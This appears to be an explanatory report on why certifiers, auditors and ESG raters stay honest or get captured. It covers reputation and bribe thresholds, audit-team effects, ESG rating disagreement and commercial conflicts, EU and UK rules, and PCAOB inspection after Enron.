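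The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it approved the false accounts of Enron, an energy company. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, says that documented cases of capture are fairly rare. But bribes that stay secret are never documented, so this is weak evidence that capture itself is rare. It is more useful to work out when lying would be profitable.

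### When a lie costs more than it earns

Take a small certifier that makes a profit of $20,000 a year, and whose owner values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. Its future profits are worth $180,000 today ($18,000 for next year, $16,200 for the year after, and so on). If a false certificate were certain to come out, and nobody would hire the certifier afterwards, it should refuse any bribe below $180,000. More generally, honesty pays if:

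bribe < p × δπ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here p is the chance of exposure, π is the yearly profit, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar next year (0.9 in this example).

When p is 1, this is a simplified form of Strausz's condition, because buyers in his model always discover a product's true quality by using it. Buyers usually can't tell whether a product has a credence attribute, even after using it. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the certifier's reputation deters only bribes below $36,000. Dividing the profit among five certifiers has the same effect, because each then earns $4,000 a year and has only $36,000 to lose even if exposure is certain. With five certifiers and a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the limit falls to $7,200.

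The chance of exposure can be much lower than that. At Ali Enterprises, the certified factory in Karachi, the audit came to public attention only after a fire. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, call the locked exits and barred windows that trapped some workers clear violations of the SA8000 standard, but the fire did not settle whether the audit was at fault. If one dangerous factory in 100 has a disaster, and buyers blame the certifier in half of those cases, p is 0.5 per cent. The certifier in the example would then have reason to refuse a bribe only if it was below $900.

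There is no evidence that anyone paid a bribe at Ali Enterprises, but the same condition applies to money that a certifier saves by skipping work. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that ran 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, which led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002. Observers mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs. Back-checks can raise the chance of exposure before a disaster happens.

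### Why honesty favours high fees and few certifiers

Strausz's model uses the same kind of market as Lizzeri's, here with products worth between $0 and $100. At a fee of $25, sellers of the better half of products buy an accurate certificate, and the rest sell uncertified for $25. A false top certificate would raise the price of a worthless product from $25 to $100, so its seller would pay a bribe of up to $75.

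A higher fee can help keep a certifier honest in two ways. It gives the certifier more to lose, at least until it drives too many clients away. It also leads more sellers of decent products to go uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products and makes a false certificate less valuable. Because of this second effect, honesty sometimes requires a fee above the one that earns a monopolist the most. The difference is small in this example. If inspections are free, a certifier with a discount factor of 0.855 stays honest at a fee of $29 but not at $25.

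The number of certifiers matters much more. The table applies Strausz's condition with a discount factor of 0.95, free inspections and equal market shares.

| Certifiers in the market | Lowest fee that keeps them honest | Sellers who buy a certificate, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.60 | 89 |
| 2 | $12.20 | 76 |
| 3 | $22.00 | 56 |
| 4 or more | No fee is high enough | None |

Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave a single certifier. In the model, rivals undercut each other until the fee reaches $5.60. This is the lowest fee at which a certifier can stay honest, and it can do so only if it serves the whole market. Buyers know this and ignore certificates from any certifier that charges less.

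But a certifier that already has a monopoly doesn't have to charge the lowest fee that would keep it honest. It earns the most by charging $25, and at that fee only 50 sellers get a certificate instead of 89. In a real market, a small factory that can't afford the certificate loses a reason to become safe.

The advantage of concentration also helps explain why producers hire certifiers instead of vouching for themselves. If ten producers take turns selling, each can be trusted to describe its own products only if its discount factor is at least about 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten can be trusted with a discount factor as low as about 0.854, because it risks losing future income from all of them but can take only one bribe at a time.

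However, real certifiers often inspect many clients at once and could cut corners on all of them. *The Value of Delegated Quality Control and Market Size* (Saak, 2016) allows for this and still finds that a certifier with more clients needs a lower fee per client to stay honest, because consumers can detect shirking more easily when it affects many clients.

### Why a lenient certifier can keep its clients

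All of these figures apply only if exposure ends the certifier's business. If exposure costs the certifier only a quarter of its future profits, the largest bribe that guaranteed exposure deters falls from $180,000 to $45,000.

In *Intermediaries Revisited*, the law professor Barnett argues that established certifiers usually face this milder penalty. A buyer who leaves has to assess another certifier and learn to read its reports, and a seller who leaves has to supply its data again. A manager may also prefer a famous certifier because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. New certifiers have to charge very little until they have built a record.

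These barriers give an established certifier future profits to protect, but they also let it cut some corners without losing users. Barnett expects it to reduce its effort until its users are almost ready to leave. Suppose switching would cost a retailer $50,000, and each tenth of the inspection work the certifier drops costs the retailer $10,000. The certifier can then drop almost half the work without losing the retailer.

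As evidence, Barnett points out that no new firm began auditing large public companies in the decade after Andersen's collapse, and that there was no meaningful entry into bond rating after the 2008 crisis, despite widespread criticism of the agencies. This shows that established certifiers are hard to replace, but it does not measure how much work they skip. Andersen's clients did leave, so barriers to entry do not protect a certifier from every scandal.

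Regulation cannot easily fix this problem. Making entry easier reduces the profits that give certifiers a reason to be honest, and Barnett warns that heavier liability can drive them out of the market. He suggests that regulators consider encouraging nonprofits, mutuals and partnerships, which limit how much owners and managers can gain from lax certification. These forms seem to be associated with fewer failures, though he does not think this is enough to justify requiring them. Reputation may also restrain these certifiers less, since managers who cannot share in the profits have less to lose from a scandal.

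In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier with a very good reputation for accuracy can profit from becoming a little less accurate. Sellers pay before they know whether they will pass. Suppose there are 50 good sellers and 50 bad ones. If the certifier catches nearly all the bad ones, they stop applying and it earns only 50 fees. If it catches half of them, all 100 sellers may apply. If it catches almost none, buyers ignore its certificates and the good sellers leave too.

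In this model, a second certifier improves accuracy if each seller can use only one, because good sellers choose the more accurate certifier and bad sellers follow them. If sellers can use both, the certifiers share the same clients and each has more reason to be lax. This counts against Bolton and colleagues' proposal to require issuers to buy two ratings, although their model assumes that each agency's accuracy is fixed.

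### Vague certificates and smaller bribes

A certifier can also protect its honesty by making a false certificate less valuable. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that vaguer grades can do this.

Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are worth $100 each and the others nothing. If grades are accurate, a false top grade is worth $100 to the seller of a worthless product. Now suppose the certifier announces that it will give the top grade to only half of the good products, chosen at random, and a lower grade to everything else. The lower grade then covers 25 good products and 50 worthless ones, so buyers pay about $33 for a product with that grade. A false top grade is now worth only about $67 more to the seller than the lower grade.

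Vague grades can also reduce the certifier's profits, so it has less to lose by taking a bribe. Pollrich and Wagner find that this effect is outweighed because vague grades also make the bribes smaller. Some certifiers can therefore stay honest only if their grades are imprecise, and a rule requiring full detail could destroy trust in a market where certifiers earn little.

This does not justify every simple label. A factory that falls just short of the standard can gain a lot from a plain pass, so it may offer a large bribe. A lottery would also be hard to defend for fire safety, because some safe factories would receive the same grade as dangerous ones.

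### What changes an auditor's findings

The reputation condition treats a certifier as one decision-maker, but individual auditors visit the factory and decide what to write down. Short and colleagues studied these auditors' decisions in 16,795 labour audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company, which asked to remain anonymous, carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009. The most common industries were garments, accessories, electronics and toys.

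The auditors checked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours, underpayment and blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. Because the company had audited every factory at least twice, Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory and adjust for visit order, team size and other differences.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations found |
|---|---|
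| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

Auditors with more years at the company also found more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Having someone with a graduate degree on the team made no clear difference.

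The effect of payment, about 8 per cent, is much smaller than the 80 per cent fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two measures are different, but the comparison may still be informative. The factories in the labour study paid for some audits but probably did not choose the auditor in most cases, whereas plants under Gujarat's old system both chose and paid their auditors. This fits the idea that choosing the auditor gives a client more influence than paying for the audit.

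An important weakness of the study is that nobody repeated the audits, so a higher count could mean that a team was more thorough or that it recorded trivial or doubtful breaches. Staffing is unlikely to explain the differences between teams, because the company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. Who paid for the audit was not randomly assigned, although the company's staff told the researchers that a factory's record did not determine it.

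Short and Toffel's review of research on auditors, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, similarly finds that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, receive their fee directly from it, face more competition, or have less training.

Buyers can act on some of this without changing who pays. Short and colleagues found that companies usually choose an auditing firm carefully but then let it pick the auditors, even though clients can influence that choice. A buyer could ask for well-trained, mixed teams that have not visited the factory before.

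A buyer could also send its own staff to audit suppliers. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) found that one global apparel brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. Using in-house auditors makes sense for a buyer that wants to know about its suppliers. Outsiders should be more careful about relying on those audits, because a brand's employees may have reasons to keep bad news from the public.

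### Routes of capture

The routes below differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Route | Likely effect on reported violations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes | Fewer | Research cited by Short and colleagues on auditors in corrupt environments |
| Consulting sold alongside audits | Fewer | Review by Short and Toffel |
| Long relationship with the client | Fewer | Labour audits and the same review |
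| Dependence on one client | Fewer | Evidence cited by Bouvard and Levy that rating agencies favour issuers that bring in more revenue |
| Hopes of a job with the client | Unclear | Reasoning only |
| Coached workers | Fewer, even with an honest auditor | Survivors' accounts from Ali Enterprises |

The reputation condition can also account for how much a certifier depends on one client. Suppose the client will leave if the certifier refuses to pass it. The certifier loses that client's share of its future profits if it refuses, but risks all of its future profits if it lies. It should therefore refuse if the chance of exposure is greater than the client's share of its profits. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the certifier in the first example should refuse to pass a client that brings in 10 per cent of its profit, because refusing costs $18,000 and lying costs $36,000 on average. It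 has reason to pass a client that brings in 30 per cent, because refusing would then cost $54,000.

In a large firm, a partner can be easier to capture than the firm itself. A client may bring in 2 per cent of the firm's profit but half the income of the partner who handles the account. The firm would want that partner to resist pressure from the client, but the partner has more to lose, so someone whose pay does not depend on the client should approve the report. Shared ownership can create a similar conflict of interest, for example when an ESG rater and a company it scores have an owner in common.

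Consulting is harder to judge. Strausz notes that Andersen allegedly received lucrative extra business for approving Enron's accounts. Such work is a convenient reward because it looks like an ordinary sale and the client can stop it without dismissing its auditor. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required US accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting.

Strausz warns that such a ban may make capture worse, since it reduces the future income that an honest auditor would lose by taking a bribe. If $8,000 of a certifier's $20,000 profit came from consulting, a ban would cut the largest bribe it would refuse, if exposure were certain, from $180,000 to $108,000. An auditor that advises its client may also understand it better. Still, the research Short and Toffel reviewed links cross-selling to leniency, so the temptation to please a client that buys advice seems to matter more. A rule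 could also let auditors sell advice to companies they do not audit, which would preserve some of the income without letting clients use consulting work to reward their auditors.

An auditor who hopes to work for a client may avoid offending it, but one who wants to impress employers in general may work harder. A waiting period before auditors can join a client would reduce the risk of leniency, but would also make auditing less attractive to skilled people.

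Coaching workers to lie corrupts the evidence even when the auditor is honest. Survivors say they had to lie at Ali Enterprises. Paying auditors more does not prevent this, but skill may help. Managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn to detect child labour even when the children are absent. They also said that factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to female auditors, which may partly explain why all-male teams found less.

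### Rotation and lost expertise

The usual remedy for long relationships between auditors and clients is regular rotation of either the individual auditors or the whole firm. Rotating individuals loses less expertise. Short and colleagues measured experience as time at the auditing company, not time at a particular factory, so auditors keep it when they move to another client.

Several managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors returning to a factory could finish faster, which lowers the cost. But teams with a returning auditor found 0.3 fewer violations, so any gain from knowing the factory did not make up for what they missed or left out.

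That gain from rotation is about the same size as the effect of two training courses, so replacing a well-trained auditor with one who has taken three fewer courses would probably lead to fewer findings overall. A buyer should rotate auditors only among people with similar training. The study counted any overlap between teams as a repeat visit, so it cannot show whether a team with one returning member and several newcomers would avoid the problem.

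Changing the whole firm loses more knowledge, but it also weakens the client's threat to leave. In the earlier example, refusing a client that brings in 30 per cent of profits costs the certifier $54,000, because it could otherwise have kept the client indefinitely. If the client has to change firms in two years anyway, refusing costs only about $10,300, which is less than the $36,000 expected cost of lying. California requires companies to change the firms that verify their greenhouse gas reports every six years, according to Short and colleagues.

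However, Gujarat's three-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same plant did not prevent false reports. A firm known for leniency could replace each plant it lost with another that wanted an easy report. Rotating firms is therefore likely to work better if the client cannot choose the next one.

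## How far ESG ratings can be trusted

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, which is why *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) states that ratings shopping does not apply to ESG raters. But an independent rater can be wrong, and some ESG raters belong to groups that earn money from the rated companies in other ways.

### How a rater builds a score

A rater gathers indicators, such as how much water a company uses or whether it has a policy against bribery, from company reports, questionnaires, news and public records. The six raters that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon studied used between 38 and 282 indicators each. A rater sorts its indicators into categories such as water or product safety, scores the company in each category, and combines the scores using weights.

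Companies often disclose nothing about an indicator, and the rater then has to decide how to score the missing answer. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, report that Refinitiv, a financial data company, gave companies a score of 0.5 on certain missing items until 2020, when it switched to zero. Some raters never give a good score on a question that the company left blank, whatever its conduct. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well a company staffs its reporting department.

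Many raters also score a company relative to others in its industry. Refinitiv ranks companies within their sector on environmental and social matters, and within their country on governance. An oil producer can therefore earn a high environmental score by polluting less than other oil producers.

A company's ESG score can depend on which peers the rater compares it with. An online retailer that emits 50 tonnes of carbon per $1 million of revenue would look clean among retailers that average 80 tonnes but dirty among technology companies that average 20. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) estimate in *Peer Groups Matter* that differences in how raters classify industries and choose peers explain 30 per cent of industry-level differences in scores.

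### Harm to the world or risk to the company

An ESG score can measure a company's effect on the world or the financial risk that environmental and social problems pose to the company. These can differ widely. A bottling plant that drains a village's wells does serious harm but poses little financial risk to its owner if the villagers cannot sue and the plant has another source of water. A warehouse on a flood plain may be a large financial risk to its owner even if it does no harm.

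MSCI, one of the largest raters, designs its main ESG rating to measure financial risk to the company, so it is not a measure of the harm the company causes. The older ratings from KLD, an American firm that MSCI now owns, come closer to measuring harm, since they record "concerns" such as hazardous waste and regulatory violations. Refinitiv's score ranks companies against their peers on conduct and disclosure, so it does not directly measure total harm or financial risk.

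The main buyers of ESG scores are fund managers and other investors, who use them to choose shares and build funds. Companies cooperate with raters because their investors and customers look at the scores. In a 2025 survey of 386 corporate sustainability professionals by the consultancy ERM, 46 per cent named investor demand as their main reason for engaging with raters, down from 57 per cent in 2023. The share naming customer demand rose from 7 to 23 per cent. A retailer that uses an ESG score to choose suppliers probably cares about harm to workers, which a score designed for investors may not measure.

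### How much raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the 2014 scores that six raters gave the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The equivalent figure for credit ratings was 0.99, which they calculated from older data by converting the letter grades to numbers.

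If scores follow a normal distribution, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 will agree on which of two randomly chosen companies is better about 68 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent agreement, and a correlation of 0.99 about 95 per cent. Some companies in the top tenth of one rater's list scored below average with another.

Raters disagree for three reasons. They may cover different topics (scope), use different indicators for the same topic (measurement), or give topics different importance (weight). The following example has all three, with the weights shown as percentages.

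| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 80 (50%) | 30 (45%) |
| Emissions | 60 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Lobbying | Not covered | 10 (25%) |
| Overall score | 70 | 34 |

Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover, which is low. Rater B counts court cases brought by workers, of which there are many. The 36-point gap between the overall scores breaks down as follows:

- Dropping lobbying and keeping the ratio between B's other two weights raises B's score from 34 to 42, so scope accounts for 8 points.
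- Giving labour and emissions equal weight, as A does, raises it to 45, so weight accounts for 3 points.
- The remaining 25 points come from measuring labour practices differently.

An investor who buys both raters' underlying data can choose her own topics and weights, which removes 11 points of the gap. She still has to decide whether staff turnover or court cases are the better measure of how the company treats its workers.

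Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon did something similar on a large scale. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated each rater's weights, and recalculated the scores. On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for only 6 per cent. The results were similar with data from 2017. Under a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

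### Whether the raters are answering different questions

Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues argue that low correlations between ESG ratings are not evidence of incompetence, because raters measure different things for different users. An investor who wants to avoid tobacco and one who worries about flood damage have good reason to want different scores.

This is a fair defence of differences in scope and weight, and Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon accept it. It may also apply to some of the differences they attribute to measurement, since staff turnover and court cases are arguably different aspects of labour practices, and some of their categories, such as supply chains, are broad enough to contain several questions.

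But raters also disagree about plain facts, and differences in investors' values can't explain that. Whether the same person is chairperson and chief executive is a matter of public record, yet the correlation between raters on this point was only 0.59. It was 0.92 on whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on responsible business.

A rater's overall impression of a company may also affect the scores it gives in each category. Companies that scored well in one category tended to score well in others from the same rater, and this "rater effect" explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that raters assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company may judge everything about it kindly. Another is that companies lose marks in every category when they skip many questions. Either way,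 averaging several raters' scores will not necessarily cancel out their errors.

### Whether scores predict later violations

Raters could all agree and still be wrong, so a better test of accuracy is whether companies with poor scores go on to do more harm. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) applied this test to KLD's environmental ratings of 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. It compared the ratings with government records of toxic emissions, fines and spills.

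Among companies of similar size in the same industry, each extra "concern" in KLD's ratings was associated with nearly three times the emissions, 69 per cent more in penalties, and a rise in the yearly chance of a major spill from 14.0 to 16.6 per cent. KLD's "strengths", such as recycling or clean energy, had no large or statistically significant relationship with these outcomes. A buyer should therefore look at the concerns separately instead of using a net score, in which strengths can cancel them out.

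Much of this predictive power arose because heavy polluters tend to remain heavy polluters. After Chatterji and colleagues controlled for each company's earlier record, an additional KLD concern was associated with 33 per cent more emissions, rather than nearly triple the emissions. An investor could therefore have got much of the same information about future pollution from public records.

KLD also missed many bad performers. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, it flagged 53 per cent for substantial emissions. It flagged 81 per cent of the 31 largest polluters in absolute terms, so it was apparently more likely to overlook small but very dirty companies.

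These results concern one rater's environmental judgements two decades ago, but there is other evidence that a "responsible" label can be a poor guide to how a company behaves. *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk* examined the shares held by two large ESG funds, one based on a KLD index and the other on FTSE4Good. It found barely any correlation between whether these funds held a company and federal data on that company's conduct.

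### Scores that changed after the fact

Anyone who tests old scores needs to be sure they are the ones investors saw at the time, because a rater can revise them later. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again in September 2020. In between, Refinitiv had announced a new method and applied it to past years too. The median overall score for the same companies and years fell by 18 per cent, and the median environmental score by 44 per cent. Only 70 per cent of the top tenth in the old data remained there in the new data.

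The new scores also made ESG investing look more profitable. Companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to receive higher environmental and social scores for that year. The original environmental and social scores did not predict returns, but in the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with annual returns about 0.94 percentage points higher. No investor could have earned those extra returns using the scores available at the time.

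Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect that the user-pays model is to blame, because investors prefer scores that seem to predict returns. This is plausible, but they had no direct evidence of Refinitiv's intentions. Refinitiv gave reasons for the new method, including that some indicators matter more in some industries than in others, and a better method could change many scores.

Scores kept changing after the new method came in. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86 per cent of the historical scores changed, though only 6 per cent of companies had any change in their raw data. Some of this could be a side effect of ranking. If a rater corrects one company's figures and it drops from 10th to 90th place among 100 peers, the 80 companies it falls behind each move up a place, so one correction changes 81 scores. That would explain many small changes, but not why the new scores fit past returns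 better.

A Refinitiv spokesperson denied that the company had changed scores without announcing it, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling an additional subscription that gives access to scores as they stood on past dates. Investors who rely on a score should save a dated copy, especially if they plan to use it later to judge the rater.

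Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores are noisy but still informative, especially about stock returns. Tests of that claim should use the scores as first published.

### When the rated company is also a customer

Moody's and S&P, which charge companies for credit ratings, both expanded their ESG ratings business in 2019 by acquisition. Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG rating arm of RobecoSAM. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) asked in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* whether the new owners' credit-rating clients then received better ESG scores.

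Li and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. They measured each company's relative rating, which is its score from the purchased rater compared with the consensus of Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics. Suppose the average relative rating of credit-rating clients rises from 0.10 before the purchase to 0.25 afterwards, while that of other companies rises from 0.05 to 0.07. The estimated effect is the clients' gain of 0.15 minus the others' gain of 0.02, or 0.13. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised both groups' ratings, such as a new scoring method. The researchers made this comparison for each purchase and pooled the results.

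*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, gives the estimate as 0.134, or about 17 per cent of a standard deviation of the relative rating. If relative ratings follow a normal distribution, this would move a company from the middle to about the 57th percentile. The change is modest but could matter to a company just short of a fund's cut-off.

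The design assumes that the ratings of clients and non-clients would have changed by similar amounts without the purchases. The assumption is supported by the fact that the two groups' ratings had not diverged meaningfully beforehand. The effect was about twice as large for companies with the most intensive credit-rating relationships (0.214) as for those with the least intensive (0.108), as one would expect if business ties caused it. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG conduct, perhaps because outsiders could more easily spot an inflated score.

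Both the credit rating agencies and their clients seem to have benefited. Clients with inflated scores issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the agencies kept more of their business. But Li and colleagues could not see how the agencies had influenced the scores, and they acknowledge that they had no unbiased rating for comparison. Clients' scores might have been higher for another reason, such as answering the new owner's questionnaires more fully.

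### Conflicts that come from owners and indices

A rater can also have a conflict of interest when the rated company is not its customer. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) studied companies that shared a large institutional shareholder with KLD's parent company. Such a shareholder may want its companies to score well, because high scores can attract money into its funds. KLD gave these "sister firms" higher scores, particularly when the shared owner held a larger stake in the rater.

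Sister firms might score higher because they are better companies, since large investors choose what they own. Mirova's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* describes how the researchers addressed this using a change in the rater's ownership. Companies received higher scores only after the change made them sister firms. The increases were concentrated in topics with little financial importance for the company's industry, where investors may be less likely to notice generous scores.

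Index licensing creates another conflict of interest. Funds pay MSCI to use its ESG indices, and they usually pay more as the fund grows. An index attracts more money if its companies have both high ESG scores and good returns. In a ProMarket article about a study with co-authors, Sridharan reports that MSCI gave companies with strong share prices higher scores than Refinitiv did. The study covered 1,449 American companies between 2012 and 2019, and the pattern was concentrated among those eligible for ESG indices. If the researchers used Refinitiv's rewritten scores, which favoured companies with good returns, they may have underestimated the gap.

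### Whether the raters simply knew more

As with credit ratings in the 1970s, higher scores may reflect better information, which an ESG rater could get from its parent or a shared owner. If so, the higher scores should predict later conduct better. The studies in the table tested this in different ways. In *Navigating New Waters*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the accounting firm Deloitte in China and reached the opposite conclusion from the others.

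| Study | Tie between rater and company | Test for better information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The company buys credit ratings from the rater's parent | Whether scores became better at predicting ESG news | They became worse, and higher scores preceded higher emissions |
| Tang and colleagues | They share a large owner | Whether highly rated sister firms later did well, and whether an unconnected rater came to agree | They did worse, and the other rater did not come to agree |
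| Sridharan | The company's shares can help the rater's index business | Whether changes in score predicted penalties, board diversity or climate exposure | They did not |
| Guo and colleagues | The company buys audits from the rater | Whether scores predicted harmful events better than scores for non-clients or from other raters | They did, with no sign of inflation |

Given the first three results, better information probably doesn't explain the higher scores in those cases. However, Tang and colleagues found modest evidence that information flowed from the rater to the companies through shared owners, which could help a company improve its score without improving its conduct.

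However, later poor performance does not prove that a score was inflated. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) found that companies KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s then reduced their performance, so a sister firm might have deserved its high score and become complacent. The unconnected rater's lower opinion counts against this explanation, but it is a single comparison, and Tang and colleagues caution that they studied one rater over a short period.

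The Deloitte result suggests that a commercial tie can sometimes make a rating more informative, perhaps because auditors learn useful things about their clients. Banning such ties could therefore lose some information. A regulator could instead require raters to disclose them and test whether scores for connected companies predict later violations as well as scores for other companies do.

### What regulators now require

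Since July 2026, the European Union's Regulation 2024/3005 has required ESG raters operating in the EU to be authorised by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), with separate routes for raters based outside the EU. Existing raters have a few months to apply, so some may not yet be authorised.

The regulation requires a rater to publish how it builds its ratings and say whether they cover financial risk, the company's effect on the world, or both. If the rater combines environmental, social and governance scores into one, it must give the weights. This should help buyers avoid using a score for the wrong purpose. But the regulation does not prescribe a method, so raters can keep measuring the same topic in different ways, which was the largest source of disagreement between ratings.

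To limit conflicts of interest, a rater may not sell consulting, credit ratings or audits through the same legal entity. It can offer indices only with safeguards that separate them from its ratings. It must also identify and manage other conflicts, including those involving its owners. But a group can still own a credit rating agency and an ESG rater as separate companies. Vigeo Eiris was already a subsidiary of Moody's when its scores for Moody's credit-rating clients rose, so legal separation alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

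Kumar and colleagues think licensing raters is a mistake. They report that strict licensing in India led several established global raters to leave, which gave investors fewer views to choose from. They want regulators to focus instead on making companies publish comparable, audited data. Better data would help with disagreements over facts, but it would not stop a rater from favouring its parent's clients. Kumar and colleagues accept that raters should still have to manage conflicts of interest and explain their methods, but would rely on existing securities law and voluntary codes for this.

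The United Kingdom is moving more slowly. In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed rules that would require raters to explain their methods and data sources, and to identify and manage conflicts of interest. The FCA planned to finalise the rules in late 2026, and the regime is due to start in June 2028. Until then, British investors will mostly have to ask raters what else their groups sell to the companies they score.

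## Who checks the certifier, and who bears the loss

Europe's new rules for ESG raters determine who may sell ratings, but someone still has to catch and penalize bad raters. For certifiers and auditors, that job has fallen to government inspectors, private accreditation bodies, courts and, in a few industries, the people who lose most when a certificate is wrong. They can deter a certifier only if it expects to get caught.

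### How many reports to recheck

If an inspector rechecks a random 20 per cent of an auditor's reports, and rechecking a false report exposes it 80 per cent of the time, each false report has a 16 per cent chance of exposure (0.2 × 0.8). An auditor who files ten false reports then has about an 83 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.84¹⁰). This helps explain why back-checks of only a fifth of readings could matter in Gujarat.

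However, a certifier's expected loss grows more slowly than its reward as it sells more false certificates, because it can lose its business only once. The certifier in the reputation example would lose future profits worth $180,000 if anyone exposed it. Selling one false certificate costs it $28,800 on average. Selling ten costs it about $148,500 on average, or less than $15,000 each. If clients offer $20,000 for each false certificate, the certifier should refuse to sell one but has reason to sell ten.

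A regulator can fix this with a penalty that grows with the number of false reports. A fine of $125,000 for each false report exposed would cost the certifier an average of $20,000 per false report filed, regardless of the total. The regulator could also recheck all of the certifier's work after finding one false report.

Rechecks are sometimes wrong too. If rechecks wrongly contradict 2 per cent of honest reports, an honest auditor with 20 rechecked reports has a one in three chance of at least one mismatch. A regulator that struck off auditors at the first mismatch would lose many honest ones. Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided this by ranking auditors against each other.

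All these figures hold only if the auditor cannot tell which reports the inspector will choose. An auditor who knows can do those properly and lie in the rest without risk.

### Public inspection after Enron

In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, went bankrupt in July 2002 after inflating its earnings by $11 billion. Barnett notes that this was the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time.

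The big accounting firms used to mostly check each other. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's procedures and gave it a clean report at about the time Enron failed. A firm that reviews a rival knows that another rival will soon review it, so it has little reason to be harsh.

Congress ended this arrangement for auditors of listed companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the US audit operations of the four largest accounting firms, according to Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026). The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors reopen selected audit files and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

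The companies being audited, rather than the accounting firms, pay for most of these inspections. In 2026 the PCAOB is collecting $280.3 million from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers (Thomson Reuters, 2026). These companies cannot choose the inspector or withhold the money after a bad result.

Two studies suggest that the inspections improved audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. But countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that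 affect audits, and an auditor can issue extra warnings just to protect itself.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) instead relied on inspections starting at different times for different auditors and clients. After oversight began, share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news, so investors apparently trusted the figures more. This is useful evidence about trust, but investors cannot see audit quality directly either. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, neither study retested a random sample of audits, so neither shows how many bad audits still get through.

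Inspection fails if the auditor can find out where the inspector will look. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB. KPMG had hired PCAOB staff and obtained through them confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. It then reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived.

### The PCAOB in 2026

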